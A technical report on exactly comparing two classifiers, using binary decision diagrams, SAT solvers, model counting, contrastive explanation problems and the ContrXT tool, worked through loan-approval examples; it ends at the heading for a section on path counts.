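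Bryant's Apply operation takes a logical operator, such as "and" or "and not", and two diagrams that test features in the same order, and produces the reduced diagram of their combination. It starts at the top of both diagrams and picks whichever test comes first in the order. It then follows both diagrams down the "true" and "false" branches of that test, staying at the same node in a diagram if that node doesn't test the feature. It continues until the result is known on every branch, then reduces the combined diagram.

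For the loan models, Apply splits first on a, then on b, then on c. The table shows what remains of each model after these splits and the result of each of the two combinations.

| Answers so far | Rest of A | Rest of B | A ∧ ¬B | ¬A ∧ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a false | False | ¬b ∧ (c ∨ d) | False | ¬b ∧ (c ∨ d) |
| a true, b true | True | False | True | False |
| a true, b false, c true | True | True | False | False |
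| a true, b false, c false | False | d | False | d |

In the column for A ∧ ¬B, the last two rows are both false, so the test of c makes no difference and reduction removes it. The remaining diagram tests a and then b, and is true only if both are true, so the A-only region is a ∧ b, which represents salaried existing customers.

The diagram for ¬A ∧ B has six tests. It starts with a, and each of a's two branches then has its own tests of b and c, one of each. Both branches share a single test of d. The diagram covers the same four kinds of applicant as the B-only region found earlier by listing all sixteen.

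To avoid repeating work, Apply stores the result for each pair of positions it visits, so the number of steps can't exceed the product of the two diagram sizes. Each loan model has five positions (three tests and two answers), so Apply needs at most 25 steps, and it computes A ∧ ¬B in seven.

Bryant suggests using f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ to test whether f₁ implies f₂, which is useful for checking an update. If A ∧ ¬B reduces to "false", model B approves everyone whom model A approves, so nobody loses a loan. Applying "and" to the result and the diagram for Ψ excludes impossible combinations of thresholds. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) describes a related test of whether two formulas are equivalent on the inputs that matter. The computation required is at most proportional to the product of the sizes of the two formulas and the diagram for the inputs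 to ignore.

### How the order of tests affects size

The diagram for the B-only region shrinks from six tests to four if the order is b, c, a, d. The first test is whether the applicant is a customer, and the result is false if she is. If she isn't, the next test is whether she has a guarantor. If she has one, the result depends only on whether she is salaried, and otherwise only on whether she has savings. This order also gives a neater description of the region, as non-customers who either have a guarantor but no salary or have savings but no guarantor.

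With more features, the order of the tests can determine whether the computation is feasible. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if at least one of her n references is both recent and favourable. This has the same form as Bryant's standard example. If the diagram tests the two properties of each reference together, it needs 2n tests. If it tests whether each reference is recent before testing whether any is favourable, it needs 2(2ⁿ − 1), because it needs a separate branch for every combination of recent references. With three references, the two orders need 6 and 14 tests, and with twenty they need 40 and about 2.1 million.

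A poor order slows the computation but doesn't change the answer. Finding the best order is intractable, but Bryant reports that people who understand the problem can usually choose a suitable one, and that programs can do so with rules of thumb. The example suggests putting features that occur in the same rules next to each other. It is probably also sensible to keep all the threshold tests of one feature together, since Ψ links them.

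Both models must use the same order. Darwiche and Marquis (2002), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, note that deciding whether two diagrams with different orders have an accepted input in common is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in all cases. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* also analyses standard questions about formulas, including equivalence, implication and counting. *Trading inference effort versus size in CNF Knowledge Compilation* (2013) lists eight of them in a summary table. BDDs that share an order allow fast answers to all eight, while unordered BDDs allow fast answers to none unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

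### Why rule sets are harder than trees

A tree has a path for every input, including those it rejects, so negating it only requires swapping the labels on its leaves. Negating a rule set can make it much larger, because it lists only the conditions for acceptance. For example, the negation of the reference rule set is true when every reference is either not recent or not favourable. Writing this as a rule set requires a separate conjunction for every way of choosing one failing property per reference, so twenty rules of two conditions each become 2²⁰ conjunctions, or more than a million. The BDD with 40 tests stays the same size, because negating it only swaps its two answers.

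Checking equivalence has the same asymmetry. A single input on which two rule sets disagree proves that they differ, but proving them equivalent requires ruling out disagreement on every input. No known method avoids exponential work in all cases. Problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check make up the class coNP. Equivalence of rule sets is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class.

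Testing whether a rule set accepts every input is a special case of testing whether two rule sets are equivalent. A rule set accepts every input if no input satisfies its negation. Since a rule set is an OR of ANDs, its negation is an AND of ORs, and deciding whether any input satisfies an AND of ORs is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A fast test for equivalence of rule sets would therefore give a fast test for satisfiability.

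In *Decision Tree Approximations of Boolean Functions*, Mehta and Raghavan compare the computational complexity of such tasks for rule sets and trees. In the table, "polynomial" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the models' size. #P-complete problems are counting problems, and a fast method for any one of them would also give a fast method for every NP-complete problem.

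| Task | Trees | Rule sets | BDDs with the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negate a model | Swap the leaf labels | May need exponentially many rules | Swap the two answers |
| Decide whether two models are equivalent | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial |
| Count the inputs a model accepts | Polynomial | #P-complete | Polynomial |

Converting rule sets into trees or BDDs doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the conversion can take exponential time and space. Zantema gives formulas whose length grows linearly with n but whose smallest tree grows exponentially. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, prove that compiling even a naive Bayes classifier into an ordered diagram is NP-hard, although combining, negating and counting are efficient once the diagram exists.

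These worst-case results don't mean that a comparison of two typical rule sets will fail. If a bank has a dozen rules over twenty conditions, a computer could check all of the roughly one million combinations one by one. The hardness matters for rule sets with hundreds of conditions, where nobody can promise in advance that the comparison will finish in a reasonable time.

### Finding a disagreement with a satisfiability solver

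A satisfiability solver either finds an input that satisfies a formula or proves that there is none. Chip designers use the idea to compare a new circuit with one they trust, as Bryant's lecture slides on BDDs explain. The solver looks for an input on which the two circuits give different outputs. It chooses a value for one condition, works out which other values that choice forces, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction.

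To compare two models, one gives the solver A ∧ ¬B ∧ Ψ, and then ¬A ∧ B ∧ Ψ. Running the two queries separately preserves the direction of the difference. Solvers usually expect an AND of ORs, and trees are easy to put into that form. As Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, explain, one negates the path to each declining leaf and joins the results with "and". For A ∧ ¬B in the income example, this gives three clauses:

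- income over 80, or income over 40
- income over 80, or income at most 40, or debt at most 10
- income at most 50, or debt over 15

The first two clauses exclude the leaves where A declines, and the third excludes the leaf where B approves. Ψ adds three more clauses: an income over 80 is also over 50, an income over 50 is also over 40, and a debt over 15 is also over 10.

Suppose the solver first tries an income over 80. Ψ then makes the income over 50 as well, so the third clause forces the debt to be over 15. No clause fails, so the solver has found a disagreement. To find another, we add a clause that excludes incomes over 80 with debts over 15. Trying an income over 80 now leads to a contradiction, so the solver backtracks to incomes of at most 80. The first clause then requires an income over 40, and the second a debt of at most 10. The third rules out an income over 50, because the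 debt isn't over 15. The other A-only region therefore has incomes over 40 and up to 50, with debts of at most 10. After we add a clause to exclude it too, every choice fails, which proves that there are no other A-only regions.

With rule sets, negating B's rules gives an AND of ORs directly, but A is still an OR of ANDs. A simple solution is to take A's rules one at a time. In the four-letter example, B has the rules ¬b ∧ c and ¬b ∧ d, so ¬B is (b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (b ∨ ¬d). A's rule a ∧ b makes b true, which satisfies both clauses whatever c and d are, so everyone the rule covers is in the A-only region. The rule a ∧ c makes c true, so the first clause requires b to be true. The only applicants this rule puts in the region are therefore salaried customers with a guarantor, whom the first rule already covers.

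Each answer a solver returns is one combination of values, not a difference rule. In the income example, each region is a single combination of intervals, so two answers were enough. But a region that leaves thirty yes/no features free contains more than a billion combinations, and excluding them one by one is impractical. A solver is therefore most useful for checking whether the models disagree in a given direction, or for producing an example of the disagreement. For two trees, intersecting the leaves gives whole regions directly.

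### Measuring the size of each region

Model counting finds the size of these regions by counting the inputs that satisfy a formula (in logic, a "model" is a satisfying input). For trees, this only requires adding up the sizes of the leaf intersections, because they don't overlap. With n yes/no features, an intersection that fixes k of them contains 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs. The A-only region a ∧ b fixes two of the four features, so it contains 2² = 4 kinds of applicant.

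Numeric features have infinitely many values, so the measured size of a region depends on what one counts. Counting combinations of intervals gives narrow and wide intervals equal weight. In the income example, the pooled thresholds divide income into four intervals and debt into three, making 12 combinations. Two are in the A-only region and one is in the B-only region, a ratio of 2 to 1. But if incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and debts from 0 to 20, the A-only region contains 10% of applicants and the B-only region 7.5%.

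Mehta and Raghavan describe a bottom-up method for computing the share of inputs that satisfy a BDD's formula. Each endpoint gets the value 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", and each test gets the average of its two successors' values. The value at the top is the share. In the four-test diagram for the B-only region, the tests of a and d both get ½, so the test of c also gets ½. The test of b gets the average of 0 and ½, which is ¼, or 4 kinds of applicant out of 16. The method visits each test once, so measuring even a region with billions of inputs takes little time if its diagram is small.

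A weighted average can replace the plain one if some answers are more common than others. Suppose nine in ten applicants are existing customers, half have each of the other features, and all four features are independent. The A-only region then contains 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of applicants and the B-only region 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, although each contains four kinds of applicant. Independence is a strong assumption, since existing customers may well be more likely to have savings. Counting real applicants is better where records exist.

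Counting is harder for rule sets because rules can overlap. Model A's rules a ∧ b and a ∧ c cover four kinds of applicant each, but two kinds satisfy both, so A approves 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 kinds. With more rules, we subtract the overlaps of pairs, add back the overlaps of triples, and so on, so the sum for k rules can have up to 2ᵏ − 1 terms. Mehta and Raghavan show that counting takes polynomial time if no input satisfies more than a fixed number j of rules, since larger overlaps are then empty. For example, if no applicant can satisfy more than two of a bank's 100 rules, the sum needs only the 100 rules and their 4,950 pairs.

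## Finding the shortest statement of the difference

Two large trees can produce thousands of difference rules. Many of these rules could be merged with their neighbours, and many of their conditions could be removed. Geibinger and colleagues turn the search for a shorter exact statement into two optimisation problems. The first is to find the shortest full description of both regions, and the second is to find the shortest condition that distinguishes them.

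### The global contrastive explanation problem

The global contrastive explanation problem takes two class formulas, A and B, and asks for three formulas θ, θ′ and χ (theta, theta prime and chi) that meet these requirements:

1. θ ∧ χ ≡ A ∧ ¬B, and θ′ ∧ χ ≡ ¬A ∧ B.
2. The total size of θ, θ′ and χ is as small as possible.
3. Among the triples with the smallest total, χ is as large as possible.

The sign ≡ means that two formulas are true of exactly the same inputs. So θ and χ together describe the A-only region, θ′ and χ together describe the B-only region, and χ contains whatever the two descriptions share. The size of a formula is the number of times letters occur in it. Negation signs and the constants "true" and "false" don't count, so ¬b ∧ (c ∨ d) has size 3.

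The total counts χ only once, so stating a shared condition there adds less to the total than repeating it in θ and θ′. Geibinger and colleagues give the example of asking why one animal is a cat and another a dog. "Cannot fly" is true of both, so it doesn't belong in θ or θ′, but χ may have to include it to separate cats and dogs from crows.

For yes/no conditions, they also require all three formulas to be in conjunctive normal form (CNF), an AND of ORs, where each OR is called a clause. An applicant has to satisfy every clause to be in the region, whereas fitting any one difference rule is enough.

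### Solving it for the loan models

For A = a ∧ (b ∨ c) and B = ¬b ∧ (c ∨ d), a solution is:

θ = a ∧ b

θ′ = ¬b ∧ (c ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c)

χ = true

The first requirement is easy to check. The A-only region is a ∧ b, as the decision diagrams showed. In the B-only region, b is false, so A reduces to a ∧ c and declines an applicant exactly when ¬a ∨ ¬c holds. Adding that clause to B gives θ′. The applicants who gain a loan are non-customers who have a guarantor or savings, but not both a salary and a guarantor.

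The total size is 2 + 5 + 0 = 7, and no triple can be smaller, because seven different literals (letters or negated letters) must appear in it. Both models approve a salaried non-customer with a guarantor, so she is outside the B-only region, but she would be inside it if she had no salary. If ¬a appeared in neither θ′ nor χ, losing a salary could never move anyone into the region. Similar pairs of applicants show that ¬b, c, ¬c and d must also each appear in θ′ or χ, and that a and b must each appear in θ or χ.

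We still have to check that χ can't be larger. A clause true of both regions must contain a or b, since otherwise some salaried customer would fail it. The shortest such clause is a ∨ ¬b. Moving it into χ lets us cut θ down to b, because b ∧ (a ∨ ¬b) is equivalent to a ∧ b. But θ′ still needs all five of its letters, so the total rises to 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. No other shared clause fits within seven letters either, so χ has to be "true".

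### Contrasts and likenesses

Geibinger and colleagues classify a condition by how it behaves in the two regions. All three definitions require the condition to be true throughout the A-only region:

- A weak contrast is false for at least one input in the B-only region.
- A strong contrast is false for every input in the B-only region.
- A likeness is true throughout the B-only region too.

Swapping A and B gives contrasts in the other direction. Each region of the loan example contains four kinds of applicant, so the table can show how many of the four satisfy each clause.

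| Clause | True in the A-only region | True in the B-only region | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Weak contrast, A against B |
| b | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Strong contrast, A against B |
| ¬b | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Strong contrast, B against A |
| c ∨ d | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Weak contrast, B against A |
| ¬a ∨ ¬c | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Weak contrast, B against A |
| a ∨ ¬b | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Likeness |

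The first five clauses are those of θ and θ′, and each is at least a weak contrast. Geibinger and colleagues prove that in any solution, every clause of θ and θ′ is a weak contrast in its own direction, and every clause of χ is a likeness.

The part about χ follows from the first requirement. Each region's description includes χ, so every clause of χ is true throughout both regions.

For θ, take any clause C. It is true throughout the A-only region, because θ is part of that region's description. So C is either a weak contrast or a likeness. Suppose it is a likeness. There are three cases:

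- C is also a clause of θ′. Then we can delete both copies and put one in χ. Both descriptions keep their meaning and the total shrinks, which contradicts the second requirement.
- C is also a clause of χ. Then the copy in θ is superfluous. Deleting it shrinks the total, which again contradicts the second requirement.
- C is in neither. Then we can move it from θ to χ. The A-only description still contains the same clauses. The B-only description gains C, but C is already true throughout that region, so nothing changes. The total stays the same and χ grows, which contradicts the third requirement.

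So C can't be a likeness, and must be a weak contrast. The same argument works for θ′.

The third case depends entirely on the tie-break, and another of their examples illustrates this. Suppose A accepts an input when exactly two of the conditions p, q and r hold, and B accepts it when exactly one does. Then θ is "at least two hold", θ′ is "at least two fail", and χ is "at least one holds and at least one fails", for a total of 18 letters. Moving "at least one fails" into θ and "at least one holds" into θ′ would leave χ empty and also take 18 letters, so only the third requirement rules it out.

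θ as a whole is always a strong contrast, although its individual clauses may be weak ones. If an input in the B-only region satisfied θ, it would also satisfy θ′ and χ, and so would be in both regions, which is impossible.

One could instead minimise the size of θ ∧ χ plus the size of θ′ ∧ χ, which counts χ twice because someone who reads the two descriptions separately reads it twice. Geibinger and colleagues point out that the theorem then fails, because moving a likeness that appears only in θ into χ would raise the total, so likenesses can stay in θ. But they say this measure makes strong contrasts easy to pick out from the output.

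### The minimal separator problem

The second problem, the minimal separator problem, has much weaker requirements. A separator of two formulas is a formula that is true whenever the first is true and false whenever the second is true, and the problem is to find a shortest one.

The problem has no solution when applied directly to the loan models, because both approve salaried non-customers with a guarantor, and a separator would have to be both true and false of them. Two classifiers built for the same task nearly always overlap like this, so one has to apply the problem to A ∧ ¬B and ¬A ∧ B, which never overlap. The answer is then the single condition b, because every applicant in the A-only region is an existing customer and nobody in the B-only region is. No shorter separator exists, since a formula without letters is either true of everyone or false of everyone. The condition a fails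 because one kind of applicant in the B-only region is salaried.

"The difference is whether the applicant is an existing customer" is short but easy to misread. Once we know that the models disagree about an applicant, we can use b to tell which one approves her. To find out whether they disagree, we need θ and θ′. Eight of the sixteen kinds of applicant are existing customers. Four of these lose their loans, and both models reject the other four, who have no salary. Of the eight kinds of non-customer, four gain a loan, both models approve two, and neither approves the other two. A bank manager who took b to mean that all customers lose and all non-customers gain would therefore be wrong about half of each group.

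Separators are short because they may be true or false of any input on which the models agree. In the loan example, the models agree on eight of the sixteen kinds of input. There can also be several shortest separators, and any one of them solves the problem.

Finding some separator is often easier than finding a shortest one. Geibinger and colleagues describe the minimal separator as a shortest interpolant, where an interpolant is a formula that follows from one formula and implies the negation of another. *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (2025) describes a standard way to construct an interpolant from a proof that the two formulas contradict each other. The proof repeatedly takes two clauses, one with a letter and one with its negation, and combines them into a clause without that letter, until it reaches a clause with no letters. The method attaches a formula to each clause,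 and the formula attached to the last clause is a separator. In the loan example, the A-only region supplies the clause b and the B-only region supplies ¬b, which contradict each other immediately, so the method yields b. In general, the method does not guarantee a shortest separator.

### Updates that change decisions in only one direction

Both problems give odd answers when one region is empty. Suppose the bank replaces A with a model that approves every salaried applicant who is a customer, has a guarantor or has savings. Nobody loses a loan, and the only applicants who gain one are those who satisfy a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c ∧ d.

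The A-only region is now empty, so every condition is vacuously true throughout it. Every clause that describes the B-only region therefore counts as common to both regions, and the third requirement puts all four clauses into χ. The solution is θ = false, θ′ = true and χ = a ∧ ¬b ∧ ¬c ∧ d. The whole difference is now in χ, which is supposed to hold what the regions have in common. The shortest separator does not describe the difference either, because it is the constant "false".

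The definitions are consistent, but a program that printed χ under the heading "what both have in common" would mislead users about every update of this kind. It is better to check first whether either region is empty and, if one is, report the shortest description of the other.

### Why the shortest answer is hard to find

Complexity theorists study yes/no questions, so the question here is whether a triple of total size at most k exists. Such a triple is itself the evidence for "yes", but checking it means confirming two equivalences over all inputs. The class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p") contains the problems of this form, where the question is whether something short exists such that a quick check succeeds for every input. Geibinger and colleagues prove that both the global contrastive problem and the minimal separator problem are Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Most researchers believe that such problems are harder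 than NP-complete ones.

The proof for the global problem starts from the question of whether a given formula F has an equivalent CNF formula of size at most k. Christopher Umans had already shown that minimising formulas of this kind is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Let model A reject everyone, and let F be the class formula of model B. The A-only region is then empty and the B-only region is F. If a triple has total size at most k, then θ′ ∧ χ is a CNF formula for F of size at most k. Conversely, a CNF formula for F of that size gives the triple "false", the formula itself and "true". The two questions therefore have the same answer, so a fast method for finding the shortest difference would also find the shortest CNF formula quickly.

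The proof for separators starts from a single approved applicant. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) proved that finding the shortest condition that is true of a given input and guarantees the model's decision is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For an approved applicant, such a condition is exactly a separator between that applicant and everyone the model declines. For a salaried customer with no guarantor and no savings, the shortest separator from everyone model A declines is a ∧ b, which is also the shortest reason for approving her.

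The leaf-pair method is fast despite these hardness results because it only has to produce a correct description, of any length. This is easy for trees, which can be converted into an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs in linear time, according to *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021). Proving that no shorter description exists is much harder. The hardness proofs also allow arbitrary formulas as input, and for these even deciding whether a region is empty can be intractable.

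When the inputs are trees, the problem may well be easier than the general result suggests, but it is still hard. In *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues give a simple proof that finding the fewest rules for a function is NP-complete even when the input lists the function's value for every combination of conditions. Such a list is easy to turn into a complete tree of about the same size, so finding the fewest rules for a region is NP-hard even when one model is a tree and the other rejects everyone. Separators can take any value where the two models agree, but finding the shortest one is still hard. *Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (2013) gives the same NP-completeness result for lists with some values left open. Redrawing the difference as the smallest possible tree is also hard, since *Properly Learning Decision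 Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) credits Zantema and Bodlaender with a proof that minimising a given tree is NP-hard.

The problem remains hard without the CNF requirement. Jaakkola (2026), in *Propositional formula minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under many-one reductions*, settles the exact complexity of deciding whether a formula has an equivalent of any shape with at most k letter occurrences, which had been open since at least 1979. *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (Buchfuhrer and Umans, 2008) had proved completeness only under a weaker kind of reduction, which may consult a solver for the problem several times. A many-one reduction must turn each question into a single new question with the same answer. Jaakkola presents such a reduction, which the AI model GPT-Sol-6.1 discovered. If model A again rejects everyone, the result carries over to the global contrastive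 problem with formulas of any shape.

The new proof starts from a covering problem. Given n small formulas that together cover every input, meaning that each input satisfies at least one of them, the problem is to decide whether some k of them are enough. The reduction builds one large formula with a selector letter for each small formula. It then replaces some letters with blocks of new letters, so that mentioning them adds more to a formula's size. An equivalent formula within the size limit can mention at most k selectors in one particular part, and those selectors identify k small formulas that cover every input. Buchfuhrer and Umans used a similar construction but had no explicit value for the size limit, so they had to find it using the solver. The block sizes in the new proof give an explicit limit.

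These are worst-case results, which circuit designers have dealt with for decades. According to *The complexity of formula minimization*, they routinely solve fairly large instances with heuristics. A practical tool could do the same by intersecting the leaves and then shortening each region's description with a circuit minimiser. Its output would still be exact, though perhaps a few conditions longer than necessary.

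### The implementation and three case studies

Geibinger and colleagues implemented the global problem in answer set programming, a language in which the programmer states what counts as a solution and leaves the search to a solver. The language suits the task because solving its programs is, in the worst case, as hard as solving the global problem. The program guesses θ, θ′ and χ as sets of clauses, checks the two equivalences, and uses penalties to prefer small totals and then a large χ. They also implemented two counterfactual problems about single cases, but not the separator problem, and they report no running times.

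They then trained decision trees on three standard datasets of iris flowers, wines and types of glass. For each dataset, they kept the shallowest tree with the best test accuracy, picked two classes at random and asked for the difference between them. Each of p₁, p₂ and so on stands for one of the tree's threshold tests. The last column adds a shortest separator, which one can work out by hand from the other columns.

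| Dataset | θ | θ′ | χ | Total size | Shortest separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | (¬p₂ ∨ p₃) ∧ (p₂ ∨ p₄) | (¬p₂ ∨ ¬p₃) ∧ (p₂ ∨ ¬p₄) | ¬p₁ | 9 | θ itself (size 4) |
| Wine | (p₁ ∨ ¬p₄) ∧ (p₁ ∨ p₅) | ¬p₁ ∧ p₄ | (¬p₁ ∨ p₃) ∧ (¬p₁ ∨ p₂) | 10 | p₁ ∨ ¬p₄ (size 2) |
| Glass | (¬p₁ ∨ p₂) ∧ (p₁ ∨ ¬p₅) ∧ (¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₃) ∧ (p₁ ∨ ¬p₇) | (p₁ ∨ p₅) ∧ (p₁ ∨ ¬p₆) ∧ (¬p₁ ∨ p₄) ∧ (¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂) | true | 16 | (¬p₁ ∨ p₂) ∧ (p₁ ∨ ¬p₅) (size 4) |

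(The published table has an OR between the two Wine clauses of θ. That must be a misprint, since some wines would then belong to both classes.)

The Iris result is the most readable. The two classes are the species versicolor and virginica, and the first three tests are "petal length at most 2.45 cm", "petal length at most 4.75 cm" and "petal width at most 1.65 cm". Both species share the condition that their petals are longer than 2.45 cm. If the petals are no longer than 4.75 cm, a flower with narrow petals is versicolor and one with wide petals is virginica. If they are longer, the class depends on the fourth test, which Geibinger and colleagues don't spell out. They don't spell out any of the tests for wine and glass either.

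In the Wine result, χ tells a reader almost nothing about what the two classes have in common. Its two clauses mean that if p₁ holds, then p₂ and p₃ also hold. But p₁ is false for every wine in the second class, so the clauses are true of that class only because they never apply to it. They count as similarities by definition, and they are in χ because moving them there carried no penalty.

For Glass, χ is empty and the answer is two complete class descriptions side by side, which is what Miller complained about in earlier work on contrastive questions. The shortest separator needs only a quarter of the letters. It tells the two types of glass apart but doesn't exclude the other types in the dataset.

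All three studies compare two classes of one tree, not two separately trained models. The class formulas of a single tree can't overlap, so A ∧ ¬B is just A. The studies therefore don't test removing everything on which two models agree, which is the step that matters most for an update, or merging two sets of thresholds. The trees are also small. The largest has seven tests, which allow at most 128 combinations, so the results provide little evidence of how the program would perform on two retrained trees with dozens of thresholds between them.

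The definition also doesn't address impossible combinations, which would arise with two trained trees. In the clinic example, the two models disagree only about patients aged 40 to 44 with a BMI from 25 to under 27, but their formulas also differ on seven impossible combinations. An exact triple would have to describe all eight combinations. Adding the constraint Ψ to both regions with "and" would remove the seven, but θ ∧ χ would then have to state all six threshold conditions, including "at least 18" for people who are at least 40. It would probably be better to require the equivalences only for combinations that satisfy Ψ, because four conditions are then enough.

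Later work hasn't filled the gap. *ReasonX* takes two separately trained trees, but it looks for changes to a single case that would reverse both trees' decisions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies "global contrastive reasons", which sound similar but are sets of one model's features.

### Whether shorter is better

Jaakkola defends size as a measure because an exact explanation can't be made more accurate, only easier to understand. Size is one natural measure of how easy an explanation is to understand, but two papers on a related problem suggest that it isn't enough. Both are about explaining why one individual in a knowledge base belongs to a class and another does not.

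Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Tell the Difference?*, split the explanation into what differs and what is shared, as Geibinger and colleagues do. In one of their examples, qualified nominees get a job offer and all professors are qualified. Alice is a professor and a nominee, while Bob is qualified but not nominated. The better explanation is that both are qualified and only Alice is a nominee. It is also correct that Alice is a professor and a nominee and Bob is neither, but Bob didn't need to be a professor to get an offer. Asking only for the smallest difference would also allow "Alice got an offer and Bob didn't", which is just as small but explains nothing. Asking for the largest shared part rules it out.

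In *Rethinking Explanations*, Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) prefer explanations that describe both individuals in the same terms, even when a shorter one exists. They construct cases in which the shortest explanation lists the basic facts about one individual and a derived property that the other lacks, so the reader has to work out how the two are related.

Geibinger and colleagues give similarity much less weight, because a large χ only breaks ties. In the loan example, the shared clause a ∨ ¬b was rejected because using it took one more letter. That seems right here, since "salaried or not a customer" is an awkward explanation, but for another pair of models, a shared condition might be well worth an extra letter. Mahmood and colleagues propose a user study to compare such criteria.

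## Reporting added, deleted and unchanged rules

Geibinger and colleagues look for the shortest exact description of how two formulas differ, but their case studies compare only classes within a single small tree. ContrXT can compare two separately trained models of any kind because its answer is approximate. Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues (2022), in *ContrXT*, built it for text classifiers that a developer retrains as new documents arrive. Malandri and colleagues extended the method to tables and to any pair of models in MERLIN, published online in 2023. Seveso, who worked on both tools, describes the method and its tests in the thesis, which uses the name ContrXT throughout.

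### From predictions to rules

ContrXT doesn't need access to the models themselves. Its input is two datasets, together with the labels that model A predicted for one and model B for the other. For each class, it then goes through these steps:

1. Take a sample of each dataset, starting with 10%.
2. Fit a surrogate to each model's labels, treating them as "this class" or "any other class". The default surrogate is a decision tree.
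3. Convert each surrogate into a BDD.
4. Enlarge the samples by another 10% and repeat, until the diagrams use nearly the same features as before or the data run out.
5. Combine the two diagrams into ¬A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B and A ∧ B.
6. List the paths that lead to "true" in each combination. These are the added, deleted and unchanged ("still") rules.

A text generator then turns the rules into sentences. Fitting the surrogates takes most of the time, and a run on the newsgroup posts never took more than two minutes.

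ContrXT decides when to stop sampling by computing the Jaccard similarity of the old and new diagrams, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either. If a diagram tests a, b and c, and the next one tests b, c and d, they share two of four features, so the similarity is 0.5. The measure ignores how the features are combined. For example, a ∧ b and a ∧ ¬b have a similarity of 1 although they never accept the same applicant, so sampling could stop while the rules are still changing. The released packages use all the data by default, which avoids the problem unless a dataset is too large to process whole.

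The original publications are inconsistent about what "added" means. The formulas and the code treat ¬A ∧ B as added, but in several places the thesis describes added paths as those that led to a class under the old model and no longer do. *The Good, the Bad, and the Explainer* (Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues, 2022) does the same. This report follows the formulas, which make more sense, so "added" always means that B accepts an input and A does not.

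### The three indicators

ContrXT also summarises the size of the change in each class. Let n(F) be the number of rules that it lists for a formula F, and let N be the total for all three combinations:

N = n(¬A ∧ B) + n(A ∧ ¬B) + n(A ∧ B)

The indicators are then

Add = n(¬A ∧ B) / N

Del = n(A ∧ ¬B) / N

Still = n(A ∧ B) / N

Add, Del and Still always sum to 1. *Contrastive Explanations of Text Classifiers as a Service* (Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version without Still, in which N counts only the added and deleted rules. That version can't distinguish a small change from a large one. If an update keeps a hundred rules and adds one, Add is 1 and Del is 0, just as if it had kept one rule and added a hundred. With Still in the total, Add is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The earlier version also gives 0/0 for two equivalent models, whereas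 the later one gives a Still of 1 as long as the models accept something.

### Dropping variables in the loan example

ContrXT shortens the added and deleted paths before counting them. It removes every variable that only A uses from the added paths, and every variable that only B uses from the deleted paths. It leaves the unchanged paths as they are.

For the loan models A = a ∧ (b ∨ c) and B = ¬b ∧ (c ∨ d), this removes a, the condition of being salaried, from the added paths. The BDD for ¬A ∧ B, with the variables in the order a, b, c, d, has three paths to "true":

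- not salaried, not a customer, has a guarantor
- not salaried, not a customer, no guarantor, has savings
- salaried, not a customer, no guarantor, has savings

Without a, the last two paths are identical, so two added rules remain:

- b false, c true: not a customer, has a guarantor
- b false, c false, d true: not a customer, no guarantor, has savings

These rules cover all 4 + 2 = 6 kinds of applicant that model B approves, but only four of the six are newly approved. Both models approve the other two, which are salaried non-customers with a guarantor, with or without savings. These two also satisfy the one unchanged rule, "salaried, not a customer, has a guarantor", so ContrXT lists them as both added and unchanged. The deleted rule, "salaried and an existing customer", contains only variables that model A uses, so it stays exact.

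The shortened rules are still correct about model B. B doesn't use the variable a, so if it approves a non-customer with a guarantor and no salary, it also approves her with a salary. But the rules no longer guarantee that model A declines her. The added rules cover an applicant if B approves her and A would decline her under at least one setting of the dropped variables. Model A declines everyone without a salary, so in this example the added rules cover every applicant B approves. Whenever A requires a condition that B no longer uses, the report presents all of B's approvals as new.

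### What dropping variables gains

The three original paths contain 11 conditions, and the two shortened rules contain only five. The shortened rules also contain only features that model B uses, which suits a developer who wants to know what the new model has learned. "Not a customer, has a guarantor" is new in the sense that model A had no such rule, but a reader can't tell from it who gains a loan.

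The gain can be much larger for text. Suppose model A assigns a post to a class if it contains any of ten words, and model B does so if it contains one different word. The exact added rule has eleven conditions, since the post must contain B's word and none of A's ten. ContrXT shortens this to one condition, that the post contains B's word. If each of A's words occurs in 1% of posts, independently of the others and of B's word, the shortened rule is wrong about roughly 10% of the posts it covers. That error may be acceptable for a rule with ten fewer conditions. The error is larger in a table, where half of all applicants may be salaried. Model A already approved two of the four kinds of applicant covered by "not a customer, has a guarantor".

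It would be easy to limit the damage by dropping a variable only if model A still declines everyone the shorter rule covers. To check this, one combines the shorter rule with A's diagram using "and", and sees whether the result is "false". In the loan example, a can go from the rule about savings but has to stay in the rule about guarantors:

- not salaried, not a customer, has a guarantor
- not a customer, no guarantor, has savings

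These two rules cover exactly the four newly approved kinds of applicant, and they need only one condition more than ContrXT's version.

### Path counts and region sizes

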